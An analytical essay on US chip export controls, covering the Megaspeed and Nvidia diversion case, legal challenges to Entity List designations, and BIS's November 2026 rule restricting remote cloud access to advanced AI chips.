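Nvidia's account supports this reading. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had tried to check on its chips at Megaspeed, where computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. He said Megaspeed eventually seemed unwilling to let Nvidia see every box, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Teter then put the company on the no-sell list. If this account is accurate, Nvidia acted on something it learned by visiting its customer.

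But the government had asked Nvidia about this customer only a month earlier. Huang testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Megaspeed still kept receiving Nvidia hardware through the buying surge of spring 2025. A formal request for sales records is much harder to ignore than general awareness of an investigation. Like a "red flag" letter, such a request also weakens any later claim that the seller had no reason for suspicion.

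Both accounts could be true. The request may have led Nvidia to inspect the boxes, or made it less willing to tolerate a customer that blocked an inspection. Huang's testimony doesn't settle this, because he said he had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week. I think the request probably determined the timing. If so, the government influenced the seller in 2025 by asking a question, and the 17 months were only the time it took to tell everyone else.

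That delay mattered because Nvidia's decision did not bind the server makers that buy its chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying Nvidia chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether the no-sell decision covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. If BIS had listed the whole group in 2025, these suppliers would have needed licenses too.

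Nvidia also gave the government reassurances that now look doubtful. It said its inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it was supposed to be. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records later indicated that Nvidia's count had missed 50,000 units Megaspeed bought through other hardware companies. Nvidia replied that it had since inspected more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. In November 2025, months after the no-sell decision, Huang said publicly that the company had found no diversion of its chips to China. He told the Senate that Nvidia had complied with export law and still had no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

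### What the listing added by November 2026

BIS listed Megaspeed four days after the remote-access rule took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, with an exception for certain US-related parties. BIS listed all seven firms under those three countries, so Megaspeed already needed a license for the chips that were the reason to list it.

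The listing made a license much harder to get, because BIS now presumes denial, and it extended the license requirement to ordinary items subject to the EAR. A listing in June 2025 would have made a bigger difference, because it would have required a license for Nvidia's best chips at a time when a seller could generally supply them to a Singapore-owned company in Malaysia without one.

This also bears on the argument over Footnote 4, which BIS left off all seven entries. McGuire thought the listing would do little without the footnote, and suggested that BIS had either left it off by mistake or meant to narrow the restrictions. BIS rejects his reading. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Strictly, such exports are unlawful only without a license.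 A Commerce official added that existing rules already gave BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad. Those rules do cover advanced chips, but the missing footnote could still matter for weaker foreign-made processors and networking equipment, which the rules don't necessarily cover.

The listing also led Malaysia to act. Its trade ministry said it would advise data center operators in the country not to provide the seven firms with infrastructure, space or services, Tom's Hardware reports. That could disrupt the data centers Megaspeed already runs, whereas a US license requirement for new hardware would not disrupt them directly.

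### Would more staff have made BIS faster?

According to Reuters, the committee had finished its work on DeepSeek and CXMT and Commerce had only to publish the result, so a shortage of staff does not explain that delay. Staffing also does not seem to have been the main problem with Megaspeed, because BIS investigators had spent months building the case before the Justice Department asked them to stop. More analysts or officers abroad might have detected Megaspeed sooner, but they could not have published the listing themselves.

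There is better evidence that BIS struggled to write rules. Reuters reported that many people saw the missing listings as part of a larger inability to act or issue new rules. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (July 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to the January 2025 rule for contract chipmakers, which depended on license requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, companies such as TSMC could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. BIS had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule more than a year earlier but had not done so.

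The replacement came in November 2026, and BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. BIS may have lacked people who could do the work, or the White House may no longer have trusted Commerce to do it.

Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington had given only limited help. BIS may have had too few people to do more, or it may have held back because its own investigation was paused.

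Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to address the delay by forcing a decision on blacklisting within 30 days. A deadline would suit a case like DeepSeek's, where the committee has already voted. It would be riskier early in an investigation, when officials might have to choose between listing a company on thin evidence and clearing one they still suspect.

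## How often is the government wrong, and what can a named company do?

Faster listings would mean more decisions based on little evidence. Nobody outside the government knows how many current listings are mistaken, because much of the evidence is classified or confidential and BIS usually publishes only a sentence or two of reasons. The End-User Review Committee reviews the list regularly, but the departments that made the decisions are checking their own work, and no independent body audits them afterwards.

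It is also hard to define a mistake. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk, so it can lawfully list an innocent company. Suppose BIS lists ten distributors, each of which really has a one-in-three chance of diverting chips. About six or seven of them would never have diverted any, yet the committee may have applied its standard correctly to all ten. If a listed distributor then diverts nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the listing stopped it or whether it never would have diverted chips anyway.

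### What removals and corrections reveal

Mistakes are most likely to come to light in removals, but there are few of them. In the 2010 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 49 parties and removed three, two after they appealed and one after the annual review, according to its *BIS Annual Report 2010*. In 2017, BIS's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* removed seven parties, all of which had asked to be removed. Miller & Chevalier's figures for 2025 total 143 additions and one removal.

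These numbers are weak evidence of a low error rate, because few companies seem to ask to come off the list, and the committee may not recognize its mistake when a wrongly listed company does ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List and Unverified List Requests* (2026) estimates that 20 parties will request a change to their entries on the two lists. With more than 3,400 entities on the Entity List alone, that is fewer than one in 170. Some of the rest presumably know that their listing was justified. Others may buy little from the United States or expect a request to fail.

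A removal isn't necessarily an admission of error either. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes Chinese Companies, Others From Unverified List* (2023) describes a group of Chinese companies and institutions, including Hunan University, that came off the Unverified List after end-use checks. A senior BIS official called the removals a "concrete benefit" of cooperation by companies or their host government. US officials needed Beijing's cooperation to carry out the checks, so a company's removal depended partly on its government. Restrictions can also end through a bargain between governments, as the 2025 letters on chip-design software apparently did. BIS did not say in either case that its original judgment had been wrong.

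The removal of Arrow's Chinese unit in November 2025 is harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited information about aliases, which suggests it may have misunderstood which names belonged to which company. But the promises of better compliance suggest the companies had something to improve.

Some corrections show factual errors. In one rule, BIS replaced incorrect addresses for two listed parties. A wrong address can make sellers turn away an innocent company while the intended target keeps ordering from its real office. BIS deliberately accepts some of this risk when it lists an address without a company name, because the license requirement then also covers tenants with no connection to the suspected business.

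### Petitioning the committee

A named company's formal remedy is to petition the committee. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected five petitions a year, at three hours of work each. In 2026, it expected 20, at 15 hours each. That is still only about two working days per petition, which seems little for a company that has to guess at the evidence against it.

The wait can be much longer than the committee's 30-day voting deadline. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, notes that BIS conducts its own review before sending a removal request to the committee, and the 30 days begin only when the chair circulates it. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company, spent four years on the list before BIS removed it in October 2024. Moloney also cites three other companies that waited about three years. These periods run from listing to removal, so they overstate the committee's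 delay if the companies took a long time to request removal.

When BIS removed Hefei Bitland, it said only that it had acted on information the company submitted and on the committee's review. That explanation would fit whether the company had proved its innocence or changed its suppliers.

Petitioners also have reasons not to argue that the government was wrong. According to a law firm's guidance that Moloney cites, the committee looks favorably on cooperation with the US government and assurances of future compliance. Removal also requires a unanimous vote, which is easier to win if no department has to admit a mistake. An innocent company may therefore find it easier to promise reforms than to contest the original finding, and its removal would then look like the result of changed conduct.

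### Why courts rarely examine the evidence

People who challenge a US agency in court usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It allows a judge to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence, and the agency ordinarily has to produce the record it relied on.

Congress closed this route for export controls. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, which codifies part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts functions exercised under that Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions that don't cover listings. The National Academies describe a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, so a listed company's weak position in court predates the 2018 Act.

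A company can still make two kinds of claim: that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, and that it violated the Constitution, for instance by denying the company due process. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States may not be able to invoke that right.

### Changji Esquel: a challenge to the listing itself

Changji Esquel Textile ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region where the US government says China subjects Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities to forced labor. It belonged to the Esquel Group, a family-owned clothing manufacturer based in Hong Kong. On July 22, 2020, BIS added Changji and ten other companies, including Hefei Bitland, to the Entity List. BIS said Changji practiced forced labor, which the company denied.

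Changji petitioned the committee and, on July 6, 2021, sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), says that on July 31, six days before a scheduled hearing, the committee decided to remove the company if it met certain conditions. The two sides asked the court to cancel the hearing, but by late August the government still could not say when the removal would happen. Esquel Group (2021) complained that US customs officers were detaining shipments from its factories outside China, and resumed the lawsuit. The government objected that the company had sued before the review of its protest was complete, according to Law360's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al*.

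Changji asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing while the case continued. It argued that Congress had told Commerce to keep a list of foreign threats under a policy concerning weapons, terrorism, dangerous military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph of the Act, so Changji argued that Commerce could not use this list to protect them. It also argued that BIS had not offered the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulations required.

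The district court refused the injunction, and the company appealed. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). To win, Changji had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory"; an ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough.

The judges found no such prohibition. The Act also lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the Act's purposes, which include protecting human rights, unless another law forbids that action. Changji's lawyers had conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers. The court found no clear ban on adding such companies to the existing list, and it gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy.

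The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim at all. Even if it could, the judges would not assess whether BIS had explained its decision well or had enough evidence for its findings, because that would recreate the review Congress had ruled out. They compared the lawsuit to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. They did not decide whether Changji had used forced labor.

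Advocacy groups that had supported the government welcomed the ruling. A lawyer for one of them said the court had rejected the first challenge to using the Entity List against forced labor, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*.

In 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney concludes that a court would probably still uphold a BIS listing. The Changji ruling supports that view, because ultra vires review did not depend on *Chevron* and was already more favorable to the agency than *Chevron* was.

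A later decision about a different list cast some doubt on the original accusation. In June 2022, a government task force listed Changji under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports into the United States, using the criterion for Xinjiang companies that produce goods with forced labor. In October 2024, the task force announced that there was "no longer reasonable cause to believe" that Changji met that criterion, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *DHS Places New Additions to Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2024). It kept Changji on the import list because the company bought cotton from Xinjiang, and added its parent group.

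The task force did not say whether the earlier finding had been wrong or Changji had changed its practices. But Commerce, a member of the task force, had put Changji on its own list for practicing forced labor. FEOC Platform, an online database with unreliable listing dates, still showed the company on both lists in mid-2026, almost five years after the committee had conditionally agreed to remove it.

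### Xiaomi and the two-page memo

Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, had more success challenging its place on a different list. On January 14, 2021, the Defense Department designated it a "Communist Chinese military company", which meant Americans would have to stop investing in it. The list came from a 1998 defense law with no exemption from the APA. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted Xiaomi an injunction in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The same court denied Changji an injunction that autumn.

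The Defense Department gave no explanation when it published the designation. The lawsuit forced it to produce its two-page decision memo. Officials had misquoted the statute in a way that made the test easier to meet. Under their version, a company qualified if it was affiliated with China's defense industry, but Congress had required that the company be owned or controlled by an entity with that affiliation.

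The memo's two facts about Xiaomi were that it planned to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence and that its chief executive had received a Chinese award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The judge noted that any phone maker needs 5G and AI to compete. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chili sauce brand.

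The judge acknowledged that courts give agencies more deference on national security, but still found the Defense Department's explanation inadequate and its evidence insufficient. He also held that Xiaomi did not meet the statutory definition. Two months later, the department agreed to drop the designation.

Xiaomi's win does not show that a similar share of Entity List decisions would fail in court. Companies with strong cases are more likely to sue, and the Pentagon had to establish a military affiliation, which is harder to show than a significant risk. But if Commerce had listed Xiaomi based on the same memo, the company might never have seen the memo, and a judge following the Changji ruling would not have weighed the two facts.

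The harm from a mistake can also be permanent. Xiaomi lost about $10 billion in market value within five weeks, and some large customers began to leave. The court treated the losses as irreparable partly because the government's legal immunity would prevent Xiaomi from recovering the money later.

Even companies on the forced-labor import list can get more review than those on the Entity List. Camel Group, a Chinese company, asked the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) for judgment on the agency's record after the task force refused to remove it from the list. Changji could presumably try the same against its import restrictions, but not against its export listing.

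### Alibaba's objection over Apex

Alibaba now has disputes over two of these lists. Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports that the company sued the Defense Department in June 2026 over the designation, which it said had no basis in fact or law. Five months later, BIS put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List along with Megaspeed.

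Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips covered by US export restrictions. A spokesperson said the company would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

Alibaba's denial concerns Apex's past conduct, but BIS listed Apex because of what it might do in the future. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that the specific findings behind the listing are unclear, which makes them hard for Alibaba to rebut.

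The known dealings between the companies have an innocent explanation. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a person cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Apex took some of their assets as security. The person said such prepayments were common in the industry, and Washington had for years allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

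The collateral arrangement might worry BIS more than the rental. In June 2024, Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, a Chinese-owned company could have had a claim on the hardware itself. BIS has not said whether it considered this.

Alibaba can ask a judge to examine the evidence in its Pentagon case, as Xiaomi did. For Apex, it can petition the committee or bring a narrow claim like the one Changji lost.

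### When only the supplier gets a letter

A company named in a private "is informed" letter has even fewer options. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) removal procedure is for parties on its published lists, so a company named only in a letter has no entry to challenge. The APA exemption also covers everything BIS does under the export control law, including sending letters.

The supplier that received the letter is in a better position than the customer because it can apply for a license. As Moloney points out, Congress requires the government to give applicants a reason when it denies a license. The customer has no right to a reason because it is not the applicant, even though the decision is about its conduct.

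SMIC was big enough to hear about its letter from journalists and get the details from its suppliers. A small distributor might notice only that an American supplier had stopped answering its emails. If BIS had confused the distributor with another firm of the same name, the distributor would not know there was a mistake to correct. The supplier might not bother to investigate for one small order.

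Once someone points out an error, BIS should find a letter easier to correct than a listing. Errors in a private list of risky cloud customers would also be hard to catch if the customers never learned that they were on it.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons not to hold a hearing before it lists a company. A company that knew a listing was coming could stockpile chips or move its orders to a new front company. Disclosing the evidence could expose an informant or an intercepted message and teach other buyers how to avoid detection. Moloney, who wants more transparency, accepts that the government keeps its reasons confidential mainly to protect decisions about foreign adversaries.

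These reasons don't justify everything BIS withholds. The danger of stockpiling largely passes once a listing takes effect, so it doesn't explain why the company still gets no detailed reasons a year later. Sources need protection for longer, but not all evidence is secret; both facts in the Xiaomi memo came from Xiaomi's annual report. Courts can also handle confidential material. In the Changji case, the district judge had both redacted and unredacted versions of the government's brief.

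Moloney proposes that the committee tell each listed company the specific facts behind the decision and the part of the law it relied on. The committee could leave out anything that would reveal a source. A company could then at least point out that it had left the suspicious address years earlier, or that the shipment in question belonged to someone else.

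## Can BIS already name cloud customers under present law?

A company on the Entity List loses access to goods, but for years it could still rent computing power because BIS held that renting out a chip was not an export. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts much of this renting outside the United States. It also gives BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters about such rentals, but only when the risk involves companies from Macau or Country Group D:5.

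### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the passage WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

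BIS treated hosted software much the same way. A foreign customer could use a program running on a US server without causing an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

Suppose a Chinese AI company on the Entity List wanted to train a model on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Shipping it the chips would require a license. But a Malaysian data center that already owned 1,000 H100s could let the company's engineers log in from Beijing and use them for months. On BIS's reasoning, this would not require a license because no chips would be transferred.

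As BIS tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced US AI chips. National Law Review (2026) links this to data centers that served Chinese customers, and probably also to smuggling.

### Two partial exceptions

One exception is § 744.6, which restricts certain support by US persons. That support can include performing a service, so a US cloud company could need a license to rent computing power to a Chinese military intelligence unit, even if the chips stayed in the United States.

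BIS could therefore already send a US cloud company an "is informed" letter about a customer whose work could involve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But the control generally doesn't bind foreign cloud companies, so the customer might move to one.

The other exception is a policy statement on chips for training AI models, which BIS issued in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that a supplier might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knew that the provider would train models for companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. A provider that already had the chips might also need a license, as might US persons who supported the training.

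The statement relied on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and did not create a general ban on serving Chinese customers. It was also about training AI models, so a Chinese retailer that rented chips abroad to run a finished chatbot had little reason to think the warning applied to it.

### When the new rule requires a license

BIS's "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" changed this in November 2026. BIS (2026) said when announcing the rule that companies should not be able to use data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise it.

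The rule mostly works through the hardware. Under the new § 744.24, a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology if three things are true:

- the supplier has "knowledge" that the items are destined for a certain data center;
- the data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power;
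- this access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Group D:5.

The data center can be in any foreign country, even a close US ally. No license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS does not let foreign server makers who know of the restricted use avoid the license requirement on the grounds that their machines contain only a small share of American parts.

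BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese group's subsidiaries already needed licenses to receive these chips anywhere in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Haiti and Lebanon among the D:5 countries, so a Lebanese company that rents enough chips triggers the same requirement as a Chinese one.

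### Twelve million TPP in chips

Total processing performance is a measure of a chip's speed. It counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and adjusts for how many bits each number has:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

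2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

Access to 757 H100s, or 11,984,824 TPP, therefore stays just under the threshold, and access to 758 goes over it. With eight chips in each server, that is 95 servers. Newer chips reach it sooner, as National Law Review's estimates show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
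|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license, more than twice the threshold.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. As the rule is written, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 300 times as much computing.

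Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that the rule also does not clearly settle whether an operator has to add up the computing power available to unrelated restricted customers in the same building. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s there, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have about 12.7 million.

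### Linked sites and customers' customers

A data center operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between buildings. BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to D:5 and Macau companies from what they sell to everyone else.

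The words "to or for" extend the rule to indirect customers. According to the preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, the rule applies if the data center's customer is not from a D:5 country but trains or helps train AI models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one.

The last of these could matter to many AI companies. For example, a Korean developer might rent 2,000 H100s in Japan and sell a Chinese manufacturer access to its model. The manufacturer would never log in to the data center, and the data center's operator may never have heard of the manufacturer, but the operator's chip supplier might still need a license if it knows about the arrangement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to rewrite contracts so that they can find out what their customers' customers are doing.

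### When the use changes after installation

A supplier might lawfully ship chips to a data center that has no restricted customers, and the operator might take on a Chinese company a year later. BIS treats that change as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack. The operator then needs a license before it gives the new customer access above the threshold, whether or not it imported the chips itself. WilmerHale notes that overseas data centers run by US companies are not exempt.

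Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships items without a license must tell the recipient about the threshold and that whoever later uses the items for restricted customers must get the license.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying isn't enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Under the rule, those without a license by then may "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing that puts an existing data center under this duty, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the 12 million TPP threshold.

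BIS also says it will consider adding foreign parties to the Entity List if they are involved in evading the rule. A listing could badly hurt a data center because data centers need a steady supply of new hardware.

The rule does not apply to computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that online retailers use to suggest products. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the exclusion does not cover systems with generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

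In practice, someone has to know what the customer is running. A Chinese shopping company could rent 1,000 chips to rank products and then use some of them to train a chatbot. The arrangement would no longer qualify, but the operator might not notice the change without looking inside the software.

### Who has to judge the customer?

Companies still have to judge most customers themselves. A server maker has to find out who rents computing power from the data center it supplies, and the data center has to find out who owns those customers. BIS expects the server maker to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and to be able to produce it later. The checks should cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5.

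Suppose a server maker sells 400 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center in Japan. The server maker needs a license if it knows that the data center will rent 95 of them, just under a quarter, to one Chinese-owned company. If the data center refuses to describe its customer checks, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a restricted use unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is stricter than BIS's general guidance on red flags.

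Companies mainly have to judge a customer's nationality. They don't have to decide whether the customer is dangerous, except to the extent that a recommender system counts as harmless. A Chinese game studio and a Chinese weapons laboratory count the same if they rent the same number of chips. A reckless customer with a Singaporean owner and no connection to a D:5 country doesn't count.

This makes the provider's decision easier when the ownership records are accurate. It doesn't help much with a front company such as the Singapore buyer described earlier, whose share register would look acceptable to the provider. BIS may know that the company is a front, but it would need a way to tell the provider.

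### A letter about a data center

Section 744.24 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for certain items because there is "an unacceptable risk" that they will end up in a data center serving restricted customers above the threshold, according to National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS can do this by notifying companies individually or by amending the EAR, and that the requirement can cover certain persons or destinations.

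The most straightforward option would be for BIS to inform a chip or server maker by letter that it needs a license to supply a particular data center operator because the operator is likely to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. As in the Hua Hong letters, BIS would be naming the supplier's own customer, not the company that rents chips from the operator.

BIS could probably also write to the operator, which is the closest it can come to naming a cloud customer under the new rule. A change of use counts as a transfer, so the operator can be the one that needs a license. In the letter, BIS could state that giving the Singapore company access to 800 of the operator's H100s presents an unacceptable risk, because BIS believes the company's real parent is in China. The operator would then have to refuse or apply for a license, even if the share register showed no Chinese parent.

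As with other private letters, a customer named under this power can go to another data center that hasn't received one. The power also seems to depend on the restricted use that the section defines. If BIS learned that a company with no link to a D:5 country was renting chips to plan cyberattacks, it would struggle to establish an "unacceptable risk" under this section. It would have the same difficulty with a Chinese company that rents 100 H100s, unless it had reason to expect the company to rent many more or to combine its access with that of others.

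### Renting inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power from data centers in the United States. It restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which happens to chips that stay in the United States. National Law Review also notes that the preamble refers to "data centers outside of the United States". The rule narrows BIS's position on cloud computing without abandoning it, so the old advisory opinions still matter for American data centers.

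Oddly, this makes the rule for ordinary commercial customers stricter abroad, where the US government has less direct control. A Malaysian data center may need a license to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, while a data center in Ohio may not need one to rent the same company 8,000. But American operators may be easier for US officials to question, and § 744.6 still limits their support for weapons programs and military intelligence.

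### Listed customers

The threshold in § 744.24 is the same for Chinese companies whether or not they are on the Entity List. Each can have access to up to 757 H100s abroad without triggering the license requirement, and access to more triggers it.

The gap is larger for listed companies from outside D:5 countries. Megaspeed, for example, has a Singapore owner, so § 744.24 would not cover its rentals unless its ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or it is acting for a D:5 company. Its listing requires a license for items subject to the EAR when Megaspeed is a party to the transaction. If another data center rents Megaspeed time on chips already installed, BIS's old reasoning suggests there is no such transaction. If the data center orders new chips specifically for Megaspeed, BIS would have a better argument that Megaspeed is the end user.

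BIS has connected remote access to its lists at least once. Its January 2026 policy for licensing certain AI chips to China requires the recipient to screen its customers rigorously to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties, including those barred under Part 744, which contains the Entity List (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese cloud company that receives chips on these terms has to check its customers against the list, but only because its supplier needed a license.

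BIS could write the same condition into licenses for other countries. Most data centers in Malaysia or Singapore that have no US parent company now need such licenses to get new chips. The condition would not automatically cover the chips they already have.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

BIS says that some of this renting was illegal before November 2026. Its argument depends on BIS's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. Under § 744.23(a)(3), a supplier needed a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5.

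In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says this requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments where such a company was the recipient or end user. BIS reads "for an entity" to include a company that buys the chips for installation in someone else's data center, as well as one that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50% of the data center's total computing power.

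The two controls can give different answers about the same customer:

| Data center | Chinese customer's use | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | New § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 300 H100s, or 60% | License needed | Below threshold |
| 20,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s, or 10% | No license on this ground | License needed |

BIS's reading has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and a Chinese company that pays for a whole data center's worth of chips is arguably the customer even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a company that only rents 51% of a data center. The phrase doesn't mention remote users or percentages, and a supplier would have had to set aside two advisory opinions to read it as BIS does.

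BIS's later conduct also makes its reading harder to accept. In May 2025, it relied on narrower grounds when it warned about training models for D:5 companies. When it clarified the 2023 requirement on May 31, 2026, it did not mention remote customers. It also told bona fide data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. A server maker that supplied a Malaysian data center in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would take most of the center's capacity, must therefore decide whether to report a violation it may not have committed.

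### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and over certain activities of US persons. It does not give Commerce general power over cloud services, so BIS had to connect the new rule to the movement or use of hardware.

That connection is strongest when a supplier is about to ship chips. BIS has long required licenses based on what the recipient will do with the goods, and renting out computing power is one possible use. BIS also has a reasonable argument about chips already abroad, because the Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The definition does not require the item to move. A critic could answer that a data center that has always rented out its chips does not change their use when it takes on another customer.

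The 90-day requirement is harder to defend. A data center that served the same Chinese customer before and after November 19 has not exported anything or changed its conduct. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required license would lift. BIS can still threaten to restrict future shipments to operators, which may be enough to make most of them apply for the license.

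A court challenge would probably have to meet the same demanding test as Changji's did, so doubt about whether the Act authorizes the rule would not be enough to win. A company facing penalties might have a better chance of arguing that the rule did not cover its conduct.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered settling the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the 2018 Act to let Commerce restrict foreign adversaries' use of cloud services to access controlled technology, including AI chips. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). It had not become law when BIS issued the new rule in November.

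WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Opponents of the rule can use this against BIS, but it doesn't prove them right, since an agency may want Congress to confirm or extend a power it believes it already has.

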